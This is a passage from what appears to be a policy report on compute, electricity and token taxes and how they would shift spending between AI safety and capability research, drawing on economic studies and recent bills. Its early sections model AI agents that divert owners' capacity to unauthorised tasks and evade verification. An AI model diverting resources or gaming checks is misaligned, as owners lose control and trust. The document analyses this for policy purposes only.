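Investors decide how much capacity to install before the agents decide how to use it. Each investor knows that its own agent will divert some of the capacity, but takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given because a single investor is too small to affect either. When all investors expand together, they produce three effects that none of them took into account. Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion raises the risk of a common loss, which encourages still more diversion. Everyone also becomes more likely to suffer the loss.

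All three effects lower the benefit to society of extra capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, investors stop at a capacity of 1, where the last unit costs 0.200 and brings them an equal benefit, but benefits society by only 0.141. A planner would stop at 0.86, about 14% lower. The case for a charge on capacity is the same as for any corrective tax, but the harm comes partly from how other firms' agents respond.

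A small coordinated cut in capacity helps only if agents are diverting some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong. In the example with three possible outcomes, the feedback is too strong at the middle one, and a small increase in capacity would raise welfare there. If owners could stop diversion altogether, investors would choose the right amount of capacity without a charge.

The result holds even if firms commit to hiring workers before the agents allocate the capacity. In that case the effect through wages disappears, but the two effects through risk still make investment too high.

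### Why a charge can help in one sector and harm in another

With two sectors, the result can reverse. Suppose people buy a product that combines software with a device, and firms in both sectors use AI agents. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which gives agents in that sector a reason to do more useful work and divert less. This reduction can outweigh any increase in diversion among the agents that make devices.

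In Pinter's example, the software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and the device agents divert 0.25%. The table shows the effects of introducing a small charge on each unit of capacity that firms install, with the government returning the money to households.

| Effect per unit of charge | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
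| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

A charge of 0.01 on software would cut software capacity by about 0.0044 from its starting level of 0.682. This raises welfare because most of the diversion happens in the software sector, whereas a charge on devices lowers welfare by shrinking the sector that draws software agents back to useful work. Charging both raises welfare overall because the gain from software is larger than the loss from devices.

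Even so, the gain is small. Pinter also calculated that a common charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity would benefit people as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption.

These results depend on how easily buyers can replace software with devices. If they can do so easily enough, the price of software still rises when devices become plentiful, but by less. Higher wages then outweigh the gain from the higher price, so software agents divert more, and expanding the device sector no longer reduces total diversion. A small cut in either sector's capacity then raises welfare, provided that sector's agents divert some of their capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong.

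Pinter also varied how strongly the agents in each sector valued the unauthorised task, testing 27 combinations. A little more device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. A small common charge raised welfare in all 27.

Total diversion can also be a misleading target. When Pinter assumed that a unit of diversion was ten times as dangerous in devices as in software, expanding device capacity still reduced total diversion but increased the chance of a common loss. Welfare rose because the gain in production outweighed the expected loss. A government that wanted to set different charges would need to know how much diversion occurs in each sector and how dangerous it is.

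Pinter chose the numbers in the two-sector example to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe any real industry. For the one-sector model, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and collected three answers from each. Their central answers implied that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%.

Low diversion is largely an input to this exercise, because the language models supplied the amount that agents would divert without a common risk. The exercise's own result is that a common risk would increase diversion very little at those values. Two of the 36 more detailed scenarios from the language models implied chances of loss of about 68% and 83%. The answers are opinions from systems of the kind the formal model describes, and Pinter does not treat them as measurements. Estimating the formal model properly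 would require data on how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to prices and rewards.

### Moving money from capacity to verification

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that does not work. This is a form of safety work, and more of it reduces diversion but does not always raise welfare. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful computing then becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the effect of the extra verification. Without any common risk, firms would spend slightly too much on verification, because each ignores its effect on wages. With common risk, extra verification also makes a loss less likely, so it could raise or lower welfare overall.

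Starting from the mix that firms would choose for themselves, a small coordinated shift of money from capacity to verification raises welfare, even when adding verification without reducing capacity would not. Firms have less capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so at first the amount of useful work stays almost the same. Total diversion falls, which lowers the risk of a common loss, and agents respond with more useful work.

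A charge on capacity might encourage firms to shift spending to verification by making capacity relatively more expensive. In Pinter's model, verification has a separate cost that the charge does not affect. In practice, however, other AI models running on the same kind of chips do much of the verification, as with OpenAI's monitoring. A tax on all computing would raise the cost of that verification too, so firms would have less reason to shift their spending.

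## What studies of comparable taxes and credits have measured

The models of competing developers depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI, but economists have measured how companies in other industries change their research when a tax or subsidy changes prices. The most detailed evidence comes from car patents. A study of Chinese companies also shows how much of the spending they reported as research went to other things.

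### Why theory favours a tax and a subsidy together

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled scientists who choose between improving clean technology, such as renewable energy, and dirty technology, such as fossil fuels. They choose whichever pays better. If 1 stands for the clean sector and 2 for the dirty one, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

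Π₁/Π₂ = (η₁/η₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−α)) × (L₁/L₂) × (A₁/A₂)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the sector's output, L is the number of workers in the sector, and A is how productive its technology already is. The exponent α is the share of production costs that goes to machines.

Higher prices draw scientists to the less advanced sector, whose output is scarcer. If buyers can easily replace one sector's output with the other's, the sectors' relative size and productivity matter more than price, and they draw scientists to the more advanced sector. Dirty technology starts ahead, so without a policy all research goes into improving it and its lead grows. A subsidy for clean research can reverse this, and once clean technology is advanced enough, scientists choose it without the subsidy.

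A carbon tax also makes dirty research less profitable, but in this model the best policy combines the tax, which reduces current pollution, with a subsidy that changes the direction of research. Markets misdirect research partly because scientists ignore how their discoveries will help later researchers. A government that used only the tax would usually need a higher rate, which would cut current production too much.

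How long the subsidy must last depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the relative use of two goods changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If this elasticity is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 when α is one-third, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. Between 1 and that threshold, a temporary subsidy redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing. Below 1, the two goods are complements, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on research.

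This version doesn't fit safety and capability work well, because a customer can't buy safety research instead of a capable model. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a variant with only one kind of machine, in which research can raise the machine's output or reduce its pollution. This is closer to AI, where much safety work makes an existing kind of model less harmful. In this variant, subsidies for reducing pollution must be permanent, and they slow growth because they take researchers away from raising output. If AI is similar, support for safety work would have to continue as long as developers kept making models more capable, except where customers pay for safety themselves.

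A uniform compute tax is also a poor counterpart to the carbon tax because it applies to both safety and capability work, while the carbon tax applies only to the dirty sector.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether higher fuel prices lead car companies to do cleaner research. They counted patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. Clean patents covered electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty patents covered internal combustion engines. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan.

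Oil prices are broadly the same worldwide, so fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes. Aghion and colleagues used these differences to estimate the fuel price that mattered to each company. If a company had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, they gave the US price twice the weight of the German one, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They counted only patents filed before 1986, so that later research could not affect the weights. They then compared companies whose fuel prices had moved differently, controlling for each company's fixed characteristics and for changes common to all companies in a given year.

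Aghion and colleagues found that a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones the following year, raising the ratio of clean to dirty patents by about 16%. A 10% higher fuel tax was associated with about 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. Smaller effects are to be expected for taxes, since they are only part of the price at the pump.

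The decrease in dirty patents is better established than the increase in clean ones. With one of the alternative statistical methods, the increase in clean patents was not significant, meaning that chance could explain it. With fuel taxes, the increase was significant only under the preferred method. When Aghion and colleagues restricted the data to 1991–2005, the preferred method still showed an increase in clean patents, but its estimate for dirty patents was no longer significant.

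The review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022) also reports ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. But the size of the response varies a great deal. Aghion and colleagues cite two earlier studies that counted improvements in fuel efficiency as clean. A 10% increase in energy prices raised the clean share of patents by about 4% in the study of the US car industry, but by only 0.6% in the study of power generation.

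Aghion, Benabou and colleagues found that companies are more likely to develop clean technology when pro-social attitudes are stronger, especially in competitive markets. Realistic increases in both pro-social attitudes and competition could have as much effect as a major rise in fuel prices. If the same is true of AI, customers who insist on safe models could change developers' research without any tax.

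### What the car study implies for AI

Fuel taxes affect car research mainly by changing which cars drivers want to buy. They barely change the cost of running a car company's laboratory. The closest counterpart in AI is a token tax that customers pay, because it also raises the cost of using the product. A levy on the compute that developers use for experiments would raise the cost of the research itself, an effect that Aghion and colleagues did not study.

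Clean cars also differ from safety work because they don't use the taxed fuel. Most depend on electricity, so Aghion and colleagues tested the effect of electricity prices. A 10% higher electricity price was associated with about 9% fewer clean patents and 4% more dirty ones. These estimates are imprecise, and the one for dirty patents could easily be due to chance.

Raising fuel and electricity prices together is more like a uniform compute tax than raising fuel prices alone. Adding the two sets of estimates suggests that a 10% increase in both prices would raise clean patents by about 3% and reduce dirty ones by about 2%, but the electricity estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Fuel taxes redirected car research because they made one technology more expensive relative to the other. A uniform compute tax would do this to safety and capability work only if compute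 makes up a larger share of the cost of one than of the other.

The car results can give a rough sense of scale. In the earlier example, a 10% levy made safety work 2.8% cheaper relative to capability work. If AI research responded to that change as strongly as car patents responded to the price of fuel relative to electricity, the ratio of safety work to capability work would rise by about 6%. A company that devoted 6% of its research to safety would then devote about 6.3%. There is no particular reason to expect the two responses to be equal, and the response in AI is probably weaker if safety and capability work are partly complements.

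#### Research that makes engines more efficient

The patents that Aghion and colleagues counted as dirty included some for engines that burn less fuel, and they called these patents grey. Grey patents resemble research that gets the same performance from less compute. A higher fuel price makes each litre saved more valuable, but it also shrinks the market for fuel-burning engines. When Aghion and colleagues separated the three categories, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 8% more clean patents, 8% fewer purely dirty ones and 3% more grey ones, though the increase in grey patents was not statistically significant.

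A compute tax could have a stronger effect on efficiency research, because developers can't avoid it by switching to a model that needs no compute. But as in the car industry, the tax would also shrink the market for the product, leaving less revenue to pay for research.

#### The effect of past research

A company's past research also affects its later research. In the car data, a 10% larger stock of a company's own dirty patents was associated with about 5% more new dirty patents but only 1% more new clean ones. A 10% larger stock of clean patents was associated with about 3% more new clean patents and made no measurable difference to new dirty ones. Companies also did more clean research if their inventors worked in countries where other companies were doing clean research.

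Aghion and colleagues simulated a permanent worldwide increase in fuel prices from 2005 levels. With a 10% increase, the stock of clean patents did not overtake the stock of dirty ones until after 2030, because the dirty stock was much larger to begin with. A 40% increase brought that forward to 2020. The 40% increase had much less effect when the simulation left out the influence of past research, because early clean inventions no longer led to more of them.

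Capability work also has a large head start over safety work. If one discovery leads to another in the same way, early support for safety work could have a growing effect, and a small levy alone might have little. But past capability work may help safety work more than past engine research helped electric cars, because the two kinds of AI research overlap more than engine and battery research do. For example, a more capable model can help safety researchers check other models.

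The car study also relied on patents in a way that a study of AI safety research could not. Each patent has a technology code, so Aghion and colleagues could sort thousands of inventions without asking companies what each one was for. Car companies also tend to patent what they invent. AI safety research has no comparable set of codes, and a company may leave no public record of an internal test that led it to withhold a dangerous model.

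### What research credits have paid for

The car study gives only weak evidence about research subsidies, the other half of the recommended policy. Aghion and colleagues found that government research subsidies had no significant effect on clean patents. They found more grey patents where subsidies were higher, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. Subsidies therefore seem to promote the research they fund, which may not be the research that would replace the dirty technology.

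Most countries subsidise company research with tax credits, which lower a company's tax bill when it spends on research. The Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (2021), a policy brief by Jake Taylor, points out that ordinary credits don't depend on whether the research is good for the public. Research on better-targeted advertising and on which controversial posts a social network should promote both qualify. An ordinary credit would therefore subsidise both safety and capability work, as long as they met the legal definition of research.

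Taylor also calls the money fungible, meaning that a company can use it for anything. If a company already plans to spend 100 on safety work and a government introduces a 20% credit for it, the company could spend the same 100, collect 20 and put that 20 into capability work. The credit increases safety work only if it leads the company to spend more on safety than it had planned.

Some of a credit can also go into higher pay. The brief cites a Dutch study by Lokshin and Mohnen that found a "wage effect of 25%", because companies used part of their tax relief to recruit top scientists. If this means that a quarter of the relief went into wages, a credit of 20 would buy only 15 of extra research at the old wage. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a credit for their salaries could also raise their pay until more people trained for the work. A credit for computing might instead raise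 chip prices if suppliers could not quickly make more.

### Relabelled research in China

*Relabelling* means reporting existing spending under a category that the government taxes less or subsidises. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used companies' tax returns to measure relabelling under InnoCom, a programme that cuts the profit tax rate to 15% for companies that qualify as high-tech. The normal rate was 25% from 2008. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 3% of its sales on research if it was large, 4% if medium and 6% if small.

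The programme gives companies near the minimum a very strong incentive to report more research spending. Suppose a large company has sales of 1,000 million yuan and a profit of 100 million. It owes 25 million in tax if it reports 29 million yuan of research, but 15 million if it reports 30 million and meets the other conditions. Moving one million yuan from another category of expense to research can therefore save it ten million in tax.

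Chen and colleagues found unusually many companies just above each minimum. They compared these numbers with what they would expect without the tax cut, and estimated that in 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by 25% among large companies, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

Part of this increase came from companies relabelling other expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, alongside general management costs. Just above the minimums, where reported research jumped, other administrative expenses dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues used this drop in a broader model of company behaviour and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. They found no sign that companies had changed the timing of their sales to qualify, and China's VAT system, which records invoices between businesses, made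 it hard to invent expenses.

The estimate depends on the paper's model and on Chinese enforcement during those years, so 24.2% is not a forecast for AI companies. A tax break for safety work could lead to more relabelling, because it is harder for an auditor to tell that an evaluation was really meant to improve a product than that an office manager is not doing research. But a simple exemption would give companies a weaker incentive to relabel than InnoCom did. If a 10% compute levy exempted safety work, a company that relabelled $1 million of computing would save only $100,000.

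The method that revealed relabelling in China might also fail for AI. If a company's reported safety spending rose and its capability spending fell by the same amount, the totals alone could not show whether it had relabelled capability work or moved real resources to safety, as the government wanted.

A minimum like InnoCom's can still be better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is easy. Fewer companies claim a credit with a minimum, so tax officials can examine each one more closely, which makes relabelling harder. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary credit increases research more than a minimum does when companies have little incentive to relabel. The advantage of a minimum may be small for the most advanced AI models, since only a few companies train them and officials could examine all of those companies anyway.

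In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a larger tax cut or a lower minimum also attracted less productive companies with more reason to relabel spending. A large tax cut for a low level of safety spending could likewise attract companies that are more interested in the tax cut than in the safety work.

### South Korea's "robot tax"

South Korea cut a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, a change that people often call the first robot tax. Cutting a credit raises the cost of a machine much as a new tax would. For example, if a robot's price is 100 and the government cuts the credit from 7% to 5% of the price, the company pays 95 instead of 93, about 2% more.

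Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation suggesting that the South Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. This is relevant to token taxes meant to protect employment, but it has little bearing on safety, because the number of jobs in a factory does not depend on what kind of research its suppliers do.

The design could be applied to AI more easily than the result. A government could make computing more expensive without a new tax by reducing an existing relief, such as the fast write-offs that many companies use when they buy chips, and it would not need to define a token or measure computing time. But this would directly affect only companies that buy equipment and have taxable profits. A safety group that rents its computing would pay more only if the data centre raised its prices.

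### Whether taxed computing would move

Faivre and Cen predict that companies could move computing to places with lower taxes, but they don't estimate how much would move at a given tax rate. The Belfer Center brief raises a similar concern that research credits could lead companies to move research teams to whichever country offers the best deal. It also mentions research suggesting that credits tied to researchers' salaries encourage multinational companies to hire at home.

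The car results do not settle this question, because a fuel tax applies where people drive. A Japanese company that sells cars in Germany can't avoid the effect of German fuel tax by moving its factories. A token tax on German customers would work similarly, as long as Germany could collect it from foreign sellers. But an AI company could avoid a levy on the electricity or chips in a German data centre by training its model in another country, and could still sell the model in Germany.

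Whether a company moves depends on the extra cost of computing elsewhere. In the earlier example, a 5% levy on $600 million of compute costs $30 million a year. Moving all of it abroad would save the company money if the extra cost of computing there, including the cost of the move, were less than $30 million a year. A company can't move a data centre building it already has, so a levy might first affect where it builds the next one.

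Companies that rent computing can move more quickly, because many cloud suppliers let customers choose which country their work runs in. A safety group might also be able to move, unless its grant or the confidentiality of a model requires it to use a particular data centre. If capability work moved and safety work stayed, the levy would raise the cost of safety work alone. If compute made up 60% of the cost of safety work, a 10% levy would then make safety work 6% more expensive relative to capability work, instead of 2.8% cheaper.

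## Compute, electricity and token levies in laws and bills

Lawmakers in Virginia have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. Members of Congress have proposed taxing AI companies on their tokens, revenue, energy use or shares, but none of these proposals had become law by early October 2026. How much any of them would change the cost of safety work depends on what it taxes, who pays, and whether it exempts research or testing. How the revenue would be spent shows what the sponsors hope to achieve, but doesn't affect the price of compute.

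### Taxes on electricity

A data centre's operator would usually pay a tax on metered power. A state could reliably exempt safety research only if it took place in separately metered space, which a small team renting a few servers does not have.

How much researchers would notice the tax depends on its rate. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a GPU and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, and the GPU rents for $2 an hour, that tax adds 2.6% to the rent. If compute makes up 60% of the cost of safety work and 90% of the cost of capability work, the shares used earlier, safety work would become about 0.8% cheaper relative to capability work.

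The tax on serving customers would also be small. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion queries. At 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would be about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year, not counting training and research.

Older chips do less computing per kilowatt-hour, so an electricity tax adds more to the cost of running an experiment on them. Under such a tax, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly used the company's oldest hardware, would have incurred more tax per experiment than a team with new chips.

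Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, Osmonbekov reports. In a TIME op-ed quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that the country would need money for free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. If the tax falls on an AI company that rents its computing, the data centre's operator has to work out how much power each tenant used. The same records could show how much a safety group used, which would make it easier to exempt the group than under a tax on the whole building.

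Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and changes to the tax treatment of AI data centres. Some of the revenue would go to displaced workers.

### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 6, 2026. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to two House committees. In October, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* listed it among the bills still awaiting action.

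An AI company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens processed, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks bills. The second is 3% of what the company receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. Both rates would rise when unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5%. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he wanted two calculations to stop companies from escaping the tax by changing what counts as a token.

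The token calculation gives the larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's AI revenue. A company with $1 billion of AI revenue would owe $30 million under the revenue calculation, and the token calculation would give a larger amount only if its tokens were worth more than $1.5 billion.

Which calculation applies depends on which tokens count. Rep. Greg Casar's press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies sell. If those are the tokens that count, their value could hardly reach 1.5 times revenue, because token sales are part of revenue. The 3% rate would nearly always apply, and the tax would work like the 3% turnover tax in the earlier example. The company would owe nothing extra for a safety project that brought in no revenue, although outside testers who bought its tokens might pay a higher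 price.

PRIA's phrase "tokens processed" could also cover free chatbots and a developer's own research. If the same company sold $1 billion worth of tokens and processed another $600 million worth for free users and its own staff, it would owe 2% of $1.6 billion, or $32 million. Every extra $100 worth of internal inference would add $2 to the tax, whether the company used it to monitor a model or to train a more capable one.

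PRIA reports that the bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. A nonprofit exclusion would help a charity that tests models but not a company's safety team. A general research exclusion would also cover capability work.

For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. A university studying such a model on its own machines would therefore owe nothing. A company that used an open-weight model to replace ten people who read transcripts for signs of deception might owe the tax, even though this is safety work.

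All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in 17 areas. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* lists scientific research among them. A university could conceivably win a grant to employ safety researchers, but the sponsors designed the programme to create jobs.

The interviewer asked Casar why he would tax a business input instead of profits. He answered that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, so the tax would raise more money when the country needed more jobs, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. But the unemployment trigger counts job losses from any cause, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax rate, and possibly the cost of AI research, even if AI had displaced no workers.

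Senator Brian Schatz planned a different tax, a progressive one on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Companies could not deduct it from their taxable profit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a non-deductible tax of 3% costs a profitable company as much as a deductible tax of 3.8%. Deductibility would make no difference to a company in a year when it makes a loss.

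### Kelly's three taxes and Sanders's tax in shares

Senator Mark Kelly first proposed an AI Horizon Fund in September 2025, in a plan called AI for America, but did not settle how technology companies would pay into it. In May 2026, he told Bloomberg Government that a tax was possible and that discussions with AI companies about the options were under way. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported on the resulting bill in September 2026. According to CBS News, the bill would introduce a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage and a 50% tax on excess profits.

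Only the usage tax could directly raise the price researchers pay for AI. The advertising tax would leave companies such as Google and Meta with less money for all kinds of research. The excess-profits tax would take half of any profit above a level set by law. If companies could deduct research spending before calculating that profit, the tax would favour neither safety nor capability work, like the ordinary profit tax in the earlier example.

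Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would instead take shares in the companies. The bill is based on the principle that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource, and it classes AI as one. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* describes a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses, which include data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

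A one-time tax paid in shares doesn't raise the price of an hour of GPU time. Each project still adds the same amount to the company's value, but the public fund owns part of the gain. The ranking of projects therefore stays the same, as it does under a profit tax with expensing. The tax could still reduce investment if shareholders expected the government to repeat it, or if companies near the $200 million threshold held back their growth.

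| Proposal | What it taxes | Who pays | Known relief for research | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives more tax | AI developers and sellers; some firms that deploy open-weight models | Some research and nonprofit uses | Public-interest jobs |
| Warren | Partly data-centre energy | AI companies | None known | Training, jobs and unemployment insurance |
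| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits | Technology companies | None known | A fund for workers and communities |
| Sanders | Company shares, once | Large AI companies | None needed for input prices | A public wealth fund |

The Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxes over other kinds of AI regulation, many of which need a larger majority. A levy on AI could therefore pass before any law defined safety work, and the levy's drafters would then have no legal definition to use in an exemption.

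### Charges by percentage and charges by token

Several business leaders have proposed simpler taxes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, prefers a 10% surcharge on token charges, which would roughly match what he says employers pay in payroll taxes. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he wants the government to keep the money in a protected fund and decide later how to support displaced workers. Mark Cuban, an investor, has suggested a flat charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens.

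A flat charge per token raises the price of a cheap model by a much larger percentage than that of an expensive one, while a percentage charge raises both by the same percentage. The table shows what a charge of 50 cents per million tokens, the top of Cuban's range, would add to the list prices of two models. Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes.

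| Price per million tokens | Claude Opus 5.5 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $4.00 | $1.36 |
| Increase from the charge | 12.5% | 37% |
| Output | $20.00 | $4.18 |
| Increase from the charge | 2.5% | 12% |

Safety groups that use cheap models to stretch a small budget could afford fewer tests under the charge. A group that sends a model four tokens for every one it gets back could afford about 21% fewer tests on Mistral Large 4, but only 6.5% fewer on Claude Opus 5.5. The charge would also make the more expensive model a relatively better buy, which would push some customers towards more capable systems.

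A flat charge per token raises the cost of monitoring especially sharply, because monitoring often uses a cheaper model and mostly involves reading. For example, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 might read 10 million tokens and write 2 million, at a cost of $80. If its owner has Mistral Large 4 read all 12 million tokens and write a 100,000-token report, for $16.74, monitoring adds 21% to the cost of the job. The charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds $6 to the agent's bill and $6.05 to the monitor's, which raises the overhead to 26.5%. Weinberg's 10% surcharge would leave it at 21%.

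Some proposals for a flat charge leave the exact rate open, although it matters a great deal. Tom Steyer, campaigning to be governor of California, proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process. If the unit is a token, a thousandth of a cent comes to $10 per million tokens, two and a half times the input price of Claude Opus 5.5, while a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000. Steyer's campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

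A flat charge per token also gives developers a reason to change how they split text into tokens. If a developer redesigned its model so that each token covered twice as much text, customers would owe half as much tax for the same work.

### Collecting a token tax

A developer can underreport tokens in more complicated ways. Irwin and colleagues point out that a developer can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the lowest count. It can also secretly answer with a different model from the one the customer paid for, or leave out reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working out its answer and the customer never sees.

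To catch this, Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies whose servers run the developers' models check the counts and report the tax to the government. The cloud company would first compare the developer's count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a norm, the average number of tokens such a model uses per run. Norway uses a similar method to tax oil. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model generates its answers.

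Only the last of these steps would be reliable now, because nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two. Companies are likely to resist it because it could expose trade secrets. The check is also less independent when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same business, as with Google. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company.

A norm could make the tax on some safety tests too high. If officials set it at 2,000 tokens per run and applied it to each run separately, a developer that reported 300 tokens for a multiple-choice test would appear to be underreporting, and the tax would be nearly seven times what it should be. Applying the norm to a developer's annual total would largely avoid this, because short and long runs would balance out.

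A token tax would also be hard to collect from companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, because no cloud company processes their tokens or bills them. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced GPUs and into hardware that reports how a company is using its chips. Without such measures, the tax would miss much of the interpretability research that universities do, since researchers need a copy of a model to study its internals. Groups that test the most advanced closed models through an API would still pay, so the tax would favour interpretability research over this testing for reasons unrelated to the value of either.

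Irwin and colleagues also propose a revenue threshold to protect small AI companies. A safety group buying from a small company would avoid the tax, but most tests of the most capable models would still be taxed because large companies make those models.

### Proposals outside the United States

No other country appears to have enacted a tax specifically on AI tokens or computing. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he was unsure how, according to Bloomberg Government. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, would prefer that countries extend their value-added taxes (VAT) to digital services the taxes don't yet cover. That approach would often raise research costs for universities working on grants, but not for companies that can reclaim VAT.

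Countries without large AI companies have a particular reason to favor a token tax because, as Irwin and colleagues note, they could collect it from customers at home even if the model ran abroad. But when European countries taxed the revenue of digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened to retaliate with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could better withstand such pressure. If only some countries joined, safety groups in those countries would pay more for the same tests than groups elsewhere.

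### Tradable compute allowances

A government could limit compute directly instead of taxing it. Bornstein and Bedi propose giving AI companies allowances to use a certain amount of compute each year. A company that used less could sell its spare allowances to one that needed more. The proposal is modelled on *cap-and-trade* systems for pollution, in which the government fixes the total and trading determines the price. Bornstein and Bedi want the system to reduce emissions and let academics and small companies earn money from efficient methods.

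A company that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. If an allowance for one hour of GPU time trades at 20 cents and the GPU rents for $2 an hour, the allowance adds as much to a project's cost as a 10% levy would. Unlike a tax, a cap fixes the total amount of compute used and lets the price vary. If AI companies suddenly wanted much more compute, the price of allowances could rise sharply, and a safety group with a fixed grant would be among the first to run short.

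The way the government hands out allowances also affects who gains. One method, *grandfathering*, gives each company a fraction of what it used in the past:

A = γ × H

Here A is the allowance, H is the company's past use and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a developer that used 1,000 units receives 900. A new safety organisation has no past use, so it would receive nothing and have to buy every unit it uses, unless it was too small for the system to cover.

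The other common method, *benchmarking*, gives a company allowances in proportion to its output, based on how much compute an efficient company would need. This rewards efficiency but could penalise monitoring. If output means queries answered, two developers that answer the same number would get the same allowances, even if one uses 100 units of compute and the other uses an extra 20 for monitoring. With a benchmark of 100 units, the developer that monitors would have to buy allowances for the extra 20. Officials could add a standard amount for monitoring, but they would then have to decide which checks qualify. Internal research on safety or capabilities would earn no allowances, because it answers no customers' queries.

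Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that scarce computing encourages efficiency. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and the company found ways to approach the performance of leading models at a fraction of the cost. A cap or a compute tax could therefore encourage this kind of capability work.

They also mention a deposit that depends more directly on safety. An AI company would pay it to the government and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. Unlike a compute tax, the deposit would give the company a financial reason to prevent accidents. It would do less to prevent a disaster that happened after the refund or cost far more than the deposit.

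### Subsidies that already make compute cheaper

Withdrawing government support for AI computing acts like a levy. Many US states, for example, exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% sales tax, ending the exemption would raise the price of a server by 6%. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their data-centre incentives.

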